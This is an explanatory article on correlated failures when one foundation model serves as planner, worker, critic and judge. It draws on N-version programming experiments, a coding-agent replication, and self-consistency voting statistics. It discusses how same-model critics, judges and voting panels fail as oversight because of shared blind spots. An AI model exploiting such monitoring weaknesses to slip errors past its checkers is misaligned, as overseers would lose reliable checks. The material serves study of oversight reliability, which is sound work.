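# Correlated failures when one foundation model fills every role in a pipeline

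## How one model comes to fill every role, and how shared failure is measured

A foundation model is a large general-purpose AI model, usually a language model, that people can direct to many tasks with written instructions, called prompts. Developers often split a large job among separate runs of such a model. One run plans the job, another does the work, another looks for mistakes, and a last one decides whether the result is good enough. Each of these tasks is a role, and the chain of roles is a pipeline. A same-model pipeline uses one foundation model for every role, while a mixed-model pipeline uses two or more models.

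From outside, either kind of pipeline looks like an office where colleagues check one another's work. The checking is less useful when the checker goes wrong on the same cases as the worker. Two components show correlated failure when they fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates would produce by chance.

### Four roles on one small task

Suppose a shop wants a short program that adds sales tax to an order. The tax office requires rounding to the nearest cent, with half cents going up. The planner turns the request into steps: add up the items, work out the tax, round it, print the total. The worker writes the program from the plan. The critic receives the request and the program and lists whatever looks wrong. The judge receives all of this and either accepts the program or sends it back to the worker.

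The roles differ in their prompts and in their context, the text that the model has in front of it. They can also differ in tools and permissions. For example, the worker may be allowed to write files and run code, while the critic can only read, and only the judge can release the program to the shop. All the roles share the same weights, the numbers set during training that determine what the model produces. They therefore also share whatever the model learned from its training data and any habits it picked up during training.

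Now suppose the model habitually rounds with Python's built-in function, which rounds a half to the nearest even number. A tax of 12.5 cents then becomes 12 cents instead of 13. The worker writes that line, and the critic and the judge both pass it because it looks just like what the same model would have written. This is a shared blind spot, a kind of error that one component makes and the component checking it misses for the same reason. A test order with a known total would expose the mistake. Such a test is an external check, one that does not rely on a model's judgment.

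Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, formally define an agent as a base model plus a prompt and a set of tools. In a same-model pipeline, only the prompt, the tools and the agent's place in the chain vary. They prove that a single conversation with the model, in which the prompt changes at every step, produces the same distribution of transcripts as separate agents would. The proof assumes that tools behave deterministically, that the choice of next step depends only on the visible history, and that the model's output is either deterministic or uses the same random draws in both set-ups. It also assumes that every role receives the whole visible history. The result therefore doesn't cover a critic that receives different information from the worker, which is one case where separate roles could still make a difference.

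*Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) scores what each role contributes. In its pipeline, a planner proposes an answer, an executor answers after seeing the proposal, and a critic gives the final answer after seeing both. A role "repairs" when it turns a wrong answer into a right one and "harms" when it does the opposite. A critic that harms as often as it repairs adds cost without improving accuracy.

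### Why builders use one model

Xu and colleagues and *X-MAS* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2025) both report that most published multi-agent frameworks run every agent on a single model. Cost is part of the reason. As a model reads text, it stores intermediate results. The next role can reuse them if it starts from the same text, but only if it runs on the same model. In one test by Xu and colleagues, running a question-answering workflow as a single conversation cut the estimated cost from $1.44 to $0.53, but the score also fell from 72.1 to 68.4.

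Using one model also simplifies the design. With several, the builder has to choose a model for each role as well as write the prompts, assign the tools and decide which role passes work to which, and the number of possible combinations multiplies.

Quality is another reason to use one model in every role. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), which combines 20 case studies with a survey of deployed systems, describes engineers trying the most powerful models they can get and keeping whichever gives the best results. Running costs matter little to these teams because the alternative is expert labour. If one model is the best available at planning, writing and reviewing, replacing it in any role for variety looks like a downgrade. A pilot by Xu and colleagues is consistent with this. A workflow that mixed two small models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, scored 85.5 on a reading test,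 while the best workflow using only Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 87.5. A search algorithm designed the mixed workflow, and the researchers caution that a better design might perform better with the same two models.

Deployed systems are more varied than the published frameworks. *Measuring Agents in Production* has figures for 22 of them, of which 41% use one model and 59% use several. But the teams interviewed mostly mix models to send easy subtasks to a cheaper one, to handle speech or specialist data, or to keep an old model running because an upgrade would break their prompts. The paper does not list independent checking among the reasons. A system with several models can still run its worker and its critic on the same one.

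### Whether the parts can be corrected separately

When the critic in a same-model pipeline keeps missing one kind of mistake, the builder can rewrite its prompt, give it more information, or add a tool such as a calculator. Retraining the model would change every other role too, because they all share the same weights. An outside provider usually controls those weights.

*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), a study based on 20 interviews and a survey of 80 people who build software-engineering agents, describes one consequence as "change nothing, change everything". Teams left their code, prompts and tools alone, but a provider's model update still made the whole system better or worse. When one model fills every role, such an update reaches the worker and its critic together. An improvement helps both, but a new defect can enter the work and the check at the same time. If nobody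 can correct the roles independently, it is unclear whether they are separate components or just one.

Two broad reviews of AI risk list the problem. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that agents built on the same base model, or using the same tools, may show correlated failures, but adds that evidence from deployed systems is still limited. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues (2025) argue that leading models are few because they are expensive to build, so many agents will share failure modes, security holes and biases. They suggest diversifying the underlying models and monitoring for correlated behaviour.

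### Two components and a thousand tasks

Suppose a worker and a critic handle the same 1,000 tasks, and the critic solves each task itself and compares answers. Each gets 200 tasks wrong, a failure rate of 20%. If their failures were independent, both would fail on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of tasks, or 40.

The correlation coefficient φ (phi) measures how far the two sets of failures line up. It is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. For failure rates p and q, the rate of joint failure is

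pq + φ × √(p(1 − p) × q(1 − q)).

Here the square root is 0.16, so with φ = 0.6 the joint failure rate is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16 = 13.6%. Out of 1,000 tasks, both components fail on 136, each fails alone on 64, and both succeed on 736. A critic whose failures were independent of the worker's would have been right on 160 of the worker's 200 failures, but this one is right on 64. Multiplying the two failure rates would underestimate the risk of joint failure by a factor of 3.4.

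The Jaccard overlap is the share of tasks that both components failed, out of those that at least one failed. It is 136 out of 264, or 52%, compared with the 11% expected if the failures were unrelated. This measure is the closest of these to what a user notices, because it is the share of observed failures on which a second component doesn't help.

The log odds ratio compares the critic's odds of failing when the worker has failed with its odds of failing when the worker has succeeded. The first odds are 136 to 64, a little over 2 to 1, and the second are 64 to 736, about 1 to 11.5. Their ratio is roughly 24, and its natural logarithm is about 3.2. A log odds ratio of zero would mean no association.

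The measures diverge when failure rates change. Suppose the builder switches to a weaker critic that fails on 400 tasks, while the odds ratio stays about the same. Both components now fail on 180 tasks, only the worker fails on 20, only the critic fails on 220, and neither fails on 580.

| Measure | Critic fails on 20% | Critic fails on 40% | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint failure | 13.6% | 18% | How often both fail |
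| φ | 0.60 | 0.51 | How closely the two sets of failures line up |
| Jaccard overlap | 52% | 43% | Share of failures that hit both |
| Log odds ratio | 3.2 | 3.2 | How much one failure raises the odds of the other |

The weaker critic has only added failures of its own, but this makes it look more independent when measured by φ or the overlap. With failure rates this different, φ could not exceed 0.61 even if the critic failed every task the worker failed. The log odds ratio does not depend on the failure rates in this way.

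The problem appears in real data from *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), which kept one agent fixed and replaced its partner with either a smaller model from the same vendor or a model from another vendor. The smaller model failed alone on 757 of 6,000 tasks, and the other vendor's model on 225. The overlap was 74% for the same-vendor pair and 79% for the cross-vendor pair, which makes failures look more alike across vendors, but the log odds ratios did not differ significantly. Reporting both measures seems right, because the overlap describes how a particular pair will behave in service, while the log odds ratio is the safer guide to whether a substitution has made the pair less alike.

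### Whether the wrong answers are the same

All the measures so far record only whether a component failed. But a critic that compares answers will detect a disagreement even when both answers are wrong. If the worker outputs 12 cents and the critic outputs 15, somebody will look again.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA), which measures how much two models agree on multiple-choice questions after adjusting for their accuracy. The adjustment matters because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time, for example, are both right on 81% of questions. CAPA starts with how often the two models choose the same option, right or wrong, using the probabilities they give to each option where these are available.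 It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracies, and divides the result by the most agreement possible beyond that expected level. A value of 0 means agreement at chance level, and 1 means complete agreement.

If every task in the example has four options, CAPA is 0.63 when the worker and the critic choose the same wrong option on all 136 joint failures, and 0.24 when they choose different wrong options every time. φ is 0.6 in both cases. Although CAPA adjusts for accuracy, unequal failure rates still affect it. On questions with only two options, it is 0.60 for the original pair and 0.45 for the pair with the weaker critic.

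### What a panel of votes is worth

Some pipelines replace the single judge with a panel that votes. The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information as the panel's correlated ones. For n votes whose errors have an average correlation of ρ (rho), it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

The formula comes from survey statistics. Averaging n independent votes divides the variance of one vote by n. Correlation between the votes multiplies the variance of the average by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, and the formula gives the number of independent votes whose average would have the same variance.

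Nine votes with ρ = 0.44 are equivalent to 9 / 4.52, or about two, independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found the same for a panel of nine language models comparing pairs of answers. Adding members hardly helps, because a hundred votes with the same correlation would be equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and no number of them could exceed 1/ρ, about 2.3.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, warn against reading this figure as a forecast of how often the panel will be right. In their tests, a panel of three strong models was worth 1.4 votes, and its majority was right 93.3% of the time. A panel of eleven strong and weak models was worth 3.8 votes, but its majority was right 91.5% of the time. The smaller panel was more accurate because its members were better judges. An average correlation can also hide the pattern of errors.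 When a weakness affects only a subgroup of judges, the average can fall while majority decisions get worse.

### Shared difficulty and shared blind spots

Some tasks are hard for any system, so two components with no defect in common will still tend to fail on them together. Because of this shared difficulty, a high correlation between failures does not by itself prove a shared blind spot.

Differences in task difficulty can account for all of the correlation in the example. Suppose that 200 of the 1,000 tasks are hard, and that each component fails on 82% of those and 4.5% of the other 800, which is still about 200 failures each. Suppose also that the components' failures are independent within each group. They still fail together on about 134 hard tasks and 2 easy ones, for a total of 136, so φ is again 0.6.

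The remedy depends on the cause of the shared failure. If the rounding error gets through because of a flaw in the model, a critic built on a model without that flaw can catch it. If the tax rule is obscure, another model of similar ability will probably miss it too, so the shop needs a stronger model, the text of the rule, or a test order.

Researchers estimate how much of the correlation comes from question difficulty by holding difficulty fixed. Kohli used questions that had each been labelled by 100 people, and measured difficulty by how much those people disagreed. Shuffling each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty gave an average φ of 0.06, compared with 0.39 in the real data. Hossain and colleagues measured difficulty by how well a group of weaker models did. Adjusting for it changed the average correlation among leading models from 0.465 to 0.467 on one set of questions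 and from 0.42 to 0.38 on another. Both results suggest that difficulty explains only a small part of the correlation, though Hossain and colleagues say that their experiment does not identify the cause of the rest.

The way a study measures question difficulty affects how much dependence it finds between models. A question can be easy for people and hard for every language model, perhaps because developers train their models on much the same text. If researchers measure difficulty by how much people disagree, that question counts as easy, and the models' joint failure on it counts as dependence between them. If they use the performance of other models instead, the question counts as hard and adjusting for difficulty removes the joint failure, so the study would miss a defect common to all language models.

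## Programs written independently from one specification, 1986 and 2026

Engineers were arguing about correlated failure in aircraft, railway and nuclear reactor software long before language models existed. One proposed safeguard was N-version programming, which Liming Chen and Algirdas Avizienis introduced in the late 1970s. Several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. All the versions run on every input, and the system uses the majority output, so if one program out of three has a bug, the other two outvote it.

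The benefit depends on how often the versions fail together. If each of three programs fails on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on about three inputs in a million. Some advocates concluded that the programs need not be especially reliable, or that agreement between two programs could replace checking their outputs by hand. One suggested buying software by mail order from hobbyists. By the mid-1980s, pairs of separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310 and railway signals around Gothenburg. If the two programs disagreed, the aircraft system disconnected and the railway signals turned red, but the same mistake in both programs would trigger neither response.

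### The 1986 experiment

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, the specification for part of an imaginary anti-missile system. The program reads up to 100 radar points and checks 15 geometric conditions, such as whether certain points fit inside a circle of a given radius. It combines the results to decide whether to launch an interceptor. Each run produces 241 true-or-false values. Knight and Leveson counted a run as a failure if any value differed from the output of a reference program, or if the program hit a run-time error.

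Nine students at Virginia and 18 at Irvine each wrote a program. They had 15 worked examples for debugging and could consult any textbook, but they could not discuss the task with each other. To enter the experiment, a program had to pass 200 random tests. Each program was given a different set, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs, which they estimated to equal about 20 years of use.

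The programs were very reliable. Six of the 27 never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and the worst, with 9,656 failures, was right on 99%. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. Most of these joint failures involved two, three or four programs, and on two inputs eight programs failed.

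Programs written at different universities also failed on the same inputs. One program from Virginia and one from Irvine both failed on 325 inputs, although only about two joint failures would be expected if they had failed independently.

The shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at the limited precision the task required. Others checked whether three points lie on a straight line by measuring the angle at one of them, but forgot that the angle can be 180° as well as 0°. This mistake made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first also failed on all 37 of those inputs.

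*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) traced the failures to the code. Some programmers had made equivalent errors. Other errors looked unrelated but still caused failures on the same inputs, because some special cases are hard to handle in several parts of the solution. Comparing the source code for identical bugs would therefore have missed some of the dependence between the programs.

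Knight and Leveson suggested that compilers and tests might catch a programmer's individual slips more easily than common misconceptions. *Review of Software Design Diversity* (Bishop, 1995) describes a reactor-software experiment with a similar pattern. Problems in the specification, which can mislead every team, accounted for 12 of the 104 faults found, but for 10 of the 18 that remained after acceptance testing. Testing improved the programs, but a larger share of the remaining faults were of the kind that a vote among the programs may not mask.

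### The dispute over the result

Avizienis and several of his former students rejected the experiment as a small classroom exercise with casual methods and too little testing. They argued that disciplined development would have removed most of the faults. Around 1990, Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*.

They pointed out that their programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an experiment by one of the critics, though they conceded that his test inputs might have been deliberately difficult. The 200-case test was only an entry requirement, and the students had already tested their own programs. Using students was a limitation of the critics' experiments too. One participant with more than ten years of professional experience wrote a program whose failures correlated with those of a program by a student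 who had none.

The critics also cited their own later study, in which six teams working in six programming languages produced very few identical faults. Knight and Leveson replied that this study had counted faults without testing whether the programs failed together. Its 64-page specification had also dictated many of the algorithms and intermediate values, leaving the programs less room to differ. In a NASA experiment with 20 programs, researchers did test whether the programs failed independently, and they rejected that hypothesis.

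Later work partly supports the critics. In the NASA experiment, according to Bishop, three programs voting together failed only about four times less often than a single program. In a 1993 flight-control experiment with stricter management of the specification and more testing, the improvement was about 13-fold, and 11 of the 12 final programs had no known faults. Better discipline seems to reduce shared mistakes, but partly by reducing mistakes of every kind, which also leaves fewer for a vote to correct.

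Bishop raises a different doubt, suggesting that the anti-missile task may be close to a worst case for correlated failures and that other tasks might produce less correlation. Many of the task's conditions are met if any group of points in the list satisfies some requirement. A program that wrongly rejects one group still gives the right final answer if another group qualifies. The mistake shows only on inputs where no other group does, and those inputs are the same for every program, so two programs with unrelated faults will tend to fail together.

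Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence failed for their task, not that voting was useless. In their data, sets of three programs failed at an average rate of 0.004%, compared with 0.07% for single programs. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, note that people often cite the experiment as a reason to avoid separately written versions, although this part of the result was favourable. They add that some sets of three were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

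### Why independent work does not produce independent failures

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed mathematically why programmers who never communicate can still write programs that fail on the same inputs. The difficulty of an input x, θ(x), is the proportion of all the programs people might write from a specification which fail on x. Two of those programs picked at random both fail on x with probability θ(x)².

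A user cares about the average over all the inputs that will occur in practice. Writing E for that average, the probability that both programs fail is E[θ²]. Independent failures would give E[θ]², the square of the average failure rate. The difference between the two is the variance of θ:

E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

This variance is positive unless practically every input is equally difficult. When it is positive, two programs chosen this way will on average fail together more often than they would by chance, however well the teams were isolated.

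In Eckhardt and Lee's example, half the inputs have a difficulty of 0.4 and the other half 0.6. A single program fails half the time, so two programs would fail together at a rate of 0.25 if their failures were independent. The actual rate is 0.5 × 0.16 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.26. The gap is small because the two kinds of input are almost equally difficult.

In reliable software the contrast is usually much greater. Suppose 99% of inputs cause no failures, but each of the remaining 1% causes 40% of programs to fail. A single program then fails on an average of 0.4% of inputs. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together on 0.0016% of inputs, but the actual figure is 1% × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16%, a hundred times as many.

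Voting helps little here. On a hard input, the probability that at least two of three programs fail is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352. The three-program system therefore fails on 0.352% of all inputs, hardly better than the 0.4% for one program. If 60% of programs failed on the hard inputs, the vote would fail on 64.8% of them, more often than a single program. Eckhardt and Lee show that, in general, adding voters helps on inputs where fewer than half of all programs fail and hurts where more than half do, so a larger panel can be less reliable than a smaller one.

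The difficulty of an input, θ, is the proportion of programs that fail on it, whatever the reason. A complicated calculation raises θ, but so does a wrong formula that everyone learned from the same textbook, so θ does not distinguish shared difficulty from shared blind spots. Littlewood and colleagues also stress that difficulty depends on how people develop the programs. If one foundation model writes every version, θ is the proportion of failures among all the programs that model might write. An input that triggers an error the model tends to make could then have a difficulty close to 1, even if most human programmers would handle it correctly.

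Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods, for example with different languages or testing procedures. Each method has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B. If one program comes from each method, the probability that both fail is

E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B).

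The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods, and negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other. Suppose that method B, like method A, has a hard 1% of inputs, on each of which 40% of its programs fail, but that only half of B's hard inputs are also hard for A. A program from A and a program from B then fail together on 0.08% of inputs, compared with 0.16% for two programs from A. If the two methods had no hard inputs in common, their programs would never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

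It is less clear whether anyone can achieve this in practice. Littlewood and Miller found a positive correlation in Knight and Leveson's data. They found a negative one in a related experiment with planted errors, but Littlewood and colleagues call that case rather contrived. Bishop gives a more natural example from reactor software. A fault in one program could only turn a particular output into a wrong 1, and a fault in the other could only turn it into a wrong 0, so the two faults could never cause a failure on the same input.

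Using different methods also has drawbacks. Airbus used them for the A320's flight-control software, but Boeing decided against separately written software for the 777 because it would have restricted communication between software and system engineers, which is an important protection against errors in the requirements. If one method produces worse programs, using the better method twice can be safer than using two very different methods. Littlewood and Miller's clearest results apply to systems that work as long as at least one version is right. Littlewood and colleagues say that mixing equally reliable methods can make a system worse if it takes a majority vote among three versions.

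### The experiment repeated with coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) used coding agents, which are language models with tools for writing and running code, to repeat Knight and Leveson's experiment. They kept the original specification, the 15 worked examples, the 200-case entry test and the million random inputs. They used 23 models in five agent systems, including Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini. Each model wrote one program in Python, one in Rust and one in Pascal.

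Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the entry test. Twelve of the others did not produce the required program, five crashed and four gave wrong answers. Twenty-seven of the 48 programs never failed on the million inputs. But two or more failed together on 429 inputs, when about 115 would be expected if the programs failed independently. The gap was wider within each language. The Python, Rust and Pascal programs each had 419 joint failures, when about 24, 5 and 3 were expected.

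Most of these failures came from one geometrical mistake. Two of the 15 conditions involve checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. A correct program finds the smallest circle that contains all three points, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger. Suppose two points are 10 units apart on a horizontal line and the third is 1 unit above their midpoint. A circle of radius 5 contains all three, but the circle that passes through them has a radius of 13. A program that uses the larger circle will wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 10.

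Programs from different vendors and in different languages made this mistake. Among programs that failed at least once, 87 of the 158 pairs from different agent systems (55%) failed on exactly the same inputs, as did 34 of the 52 pairs from the same agent system (65%).

Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. That explains the errors in two other conditions well, because the wording allows two ways of comparing angles that give different results at limited precision. It is less convincing for the circles, where the requirement is clear and the programs used the wrong formula. That error looks more like the geometrical misconceptions of the students in 1986. The experiment cannot establish whether the models picked up the formula from similar training data, which Ron and colleagues list as a possible confounder.

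Ron and colleagues then simulated a majority vote for all 17,296 possible sets of three programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for sets of three. They call their results the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

One program failed 10,469 times and accounts for 218 of that average of 387. Without it, the average for single programs would be about 173. The average for sets of three would change little, because the other two programs nearly always outvote the bad one. For the remaining 47 programs, voting therefore reduces failures by about a quarter rather than two-thirds.

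Nearly all the failures that remain after voting come from the circle mistake. The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Of all possible sets of three programs, 31% contain at least two of these and so fail on all 419 inputs. A single program chosen at random has a 37.5% chance of containing the mistake, so voting lowers the risk only slightly. Eckhardt and Lee's formula predicts almost the same failure rate, 31.6%, for a majority of three independently chosen programs when the difficulty is 0.375.

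Voting was much better at limiting the damage from an unusually bad program. The worst set of three failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst single program. Voting may therefore be worthwhile for a developer who cannot tell good programs from bad ones in advance. It may be unnecessary if the developer can tell them apart, since none of the 11 Codex programs that passed the entry test failed on any of the million inputs.

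### How much of the possible gain voting delivers

Ron and colleagues used only one specification, so they could not show how typical their result was. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming contest problems in five programming languages. It used three kinds of prompt: a plain request, one that encouraged step-by-step reasoning and one that asked for an unconventional solution. Each model wrote five programs for every combination of problem, language and prompt.

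The researchers discarded the 41% of programs that failed any of three basic tests. They ran the rest on ten ordinary tests per problem and about 21 edge cases, such as the largest permitted input. They then simulated votes among three or five programs and counted a set as correct only if a majority of its members passed every test.

To measure the benefit, they defined redundancy effectiveness as the actual gain from voting divided by the gain that independent failures would allow:

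(reliability with voting − average reliability of the members) / (reliability expected under independence − average reliability of the members).

For example, suppose that single programs are correct 88% of the time, and that voting would raise this to 95% if their failures were independent but actually raises it to 91%. The effectiveness is 3/7, or 0.43. A value of 1 would mean that voting achieved the full gain expected under independence, and 0 would mean no gain.

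In the experiment, single programs were correct 88% of the time on average, sets of three 90% and sets of five 91%. Effectiveness was 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. It was much lower when one model wrote all the programs in a set:

| Feature compared | Three programs, all the same | Three programs, at least two different | Five programs, all the same | Five programs, at least two different |
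|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Programming language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

The results for prompts matter for same-model pipelines because the roles often differ mainly in their prompts. Asking for an unconventional solution hardly changed which tests the programs failed. But a critic's prompt asks for a different kind of work, so this does not show that a critic would miss the same errors.

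The overall figure of 0.43 may partly reflect shared difficulty, because the calculation of what programs that failed independently would achieve assumes that all tests for a problem are equally difficult. Nogueira and colleagues tried to limit this effect by analysing joint failures separately for ordinary tests and edge cases. On average, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on edge cases. But difficulty can still vary within each group.

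Comparing same-model and mixed sets gives better evidence of shared defects, because both kinds of set faced the same problems. In sets of three, each of the 12 models had higher effectiveness when its programs were combined with other models' programs than with more of its own.

The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand. One problem required working out how values on a grid were connected. The 34 faulty solutions failed in 16 different patterns, but most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, and ignoring how the values were arranged. Because the same error caused failures on different inputs, counting joint failures alone would underestimate how much the programs had in common. In Knight and Leveson's experiment, by contrast, different errors sometimes caused failures on the same inputs.

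Effectiveness measures a set's improvement over its average member, so a set with high effectiveness may not be the best choice. The two models with the least correlated failures were OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. Votes among three of their programs had an effectiveness of 0.59, the highest of any pair. The most reliable pair was GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1 mini, at 97%, but GPT-OSS alone reached 98%.

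Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models available, partly because of cost. Of the models they tested, the stronger ones had failures that overlapped less with other models' failures. But when one of these stronger models wrote several programs for the same problem, the programs still tended to fail on the same tests.

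## Many answers sampled from one model

A pipeline can also take a vote by running one model many times with the same prompt and returning the most common final answer.

The answers differ because language models generate text partly at random. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token, which is a word or part of a word, and the software picks the next one according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At zero, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher settings it picks unlikely tokens more often.

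Wang and colleagues named this kind of voting self-consistency in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They prompted the model to write out its reasoning each time, but counted only the final answers. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a vote among 40 samples raised the score of Google's PaLM 540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs no extra training or second model.

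### What the Condorcet jury theorem assumes

The usual argument for voting is the Condorcet jury theorem, which dates from 1785. *Bridging Dependence* (2026) lists its assumptions. There are exactly two options, all voters are equally competent, each is more likely to be right than wrong, and they decide independently. If each of M voters is right with probability p, and M is odd, the probability that the majority is right is

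Σ C(M, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(M − k), summed from k = (M + 1)/2 to k = M.

Here C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of M. When p is above one half, the result approaches 1 as M grows.

Suppose a model answers two-option questions. On 80% of them, it gives the right answer with probability 0.7. On the other 20%, it has learned a misconception, so it gives the right answer with probability only 0.3. A single sample is right 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 62% of the time.

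| Number of samples | Jury formula with p = 0.62 | Actual accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 62% |
| 3 | 68% | 67% |
| 11 | 80% | 75% |
| 101 | 99% | 80% |

The formula is wrong because it gives every vote the same 62% chance of being right, whatever the question, but all 101 votes are on the same question. If that question is of the first kind, about 70 votes are right and the majority is almost certainly right. If it is of the second kind, about 70 are wrong and the majority is almost certainly wrong. The vote is therefore right on 80% of questions, and taking more samples can't raise that figure. In a test with only three samples, the formula's error would be hard to notice.

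Samples from one model answering the same question are statistically independent, since the result of one run has no effect on the next. But they are not independent evidence about the truth, because they all come from the same probability distribution. Drawing more samples only gives a more exact estimate of that distribution, just as weighing yourself a hundred times on a faulty scale averages out the random variation but doesn't correct the scale's error.

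Suppose 70 of the 101 samples agree. If the votes were independent and each had a 62% chance of being right, the odds in favour of the majority answer would be about 200 million to one. The actual odds are four to one, because a 70–31 split is just as likely on questions the model gets wrong as on those it gets right.

### Sampling with an external check

Repeated sampling helps much more when something other than a vote chooses the answer. If one sample is right with probability p, at least one of k samples is right with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. On the questions where the model has a misconception, ten samples include the right answer 97% of the time. A perfect external check would pick out the right answer, raising accuracy over all the questions to more than 99%.

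Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, tested repeated sampling on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with tests that check each fix. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt each. With 250 attempts per bug, at least one fix passed for 56% of them. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

The gain from more samples depends on how good the check is, since wrong answers also get more chances to pass. If a test suite accepts 1% of wrong programs, it has a 63% chance of accepting at least one in a hundred of them. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe, 2025) reports a similar problem on AIME, a math competition whose answers are whole numbers up to 999. With 13,312 samples per problem instead of 1,024, a small model, Qwen3-4B, reached the right answer on some problems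 it had not solved before. But when GPT-5 reviewed the reasoning, the new successes turned out to be lucky guesses.

### How far voting helps

Without an external check, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer. Bay and Yearick (2026) measured this effect in *When More Sampling Hurts*, using published logs of repeated samples. The logs have up to 10,000 samples per problem for GSM8K and 256 for MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems.

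| Model and test | One sample right | Vote right | At least one sample right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B on GSM8K | 77% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 3 70B on GSM8K | 93% | 97% | 100% |
| Llama 3.2 1B on MATH-500 | 27% | 45% | 88% |

Voting helped in all three cases, but it still failed on many problems where the right answer was among the samples. On MATH-500, the gains from voting had levelled off by about 64 samples.

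Voting helped the smallest model more than the jury theorem would suggest. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the MATH-500 problems, yet the vote was right on 45%. When many answers are possible, the right one needs only to be more common than any single wrong one. For example, it wins with 30% of the samples if no wrong answer reaches 30%.

In the MATH-500 logs, too, the samples are independent once the question is fixed. Across five separate sessions, the model's success rate on a given problem varied by little more than chance would produce, with a corresponding correlation of 0.0007. Pooled over all problems, however, the correlation between two samples' successes was 0.40, because some problems are much harder for the model than others.

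This pooled correlation does not determine the accuracy at which voting levels off. It is 0.11 in the example with two kinds of question. If a model is instead right 90% of the time on half the questions and 60% of the time on the other half, the correlation is slightly higher, at 0.12. But voting then approaches 100% accuracy, because the model is more likely to be right than wrong on every question. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that, with two options and unlimited votes, the error rate is the share of cases in which a single vote is more likely to be wrong than right. If there are no such cases, correlation only slows the approach to the right answer.

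As in Eckhardt and Lee's model, more votes can reduce overall accuracy, and *Are More LLM Calls All You Need?* (2024) found this with language models. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time on half the questions and 45% of the time on the rest. Three votes raise its average accuracy from 65% to 68%, mainly because accuracy on the easy questions rises quickly. After that, accuracy on the easy questions can rise little further, while accuracy on the hard ones slowly falls. Average accuracy is down to 58% with 101 votes and approaches 50% as more are added.

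*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) compared a single sample with a vote among 64 for two small models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. Voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions improved greatly. The count of harmed questions overstates the problem, because a question counts as harmed even if voting only lowers the model's accuracy on it from 5% to zero.

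Knowing in advance which questions to vote on would help much more. Bahuguna estimates that choosing them perfectly could raise accuracy by about 10 to 14 percentage points over a single sample. But a rule that stopped early when the first eight samples mostly agreed, and otherwise used all 64, was no more accurate than always using 64.

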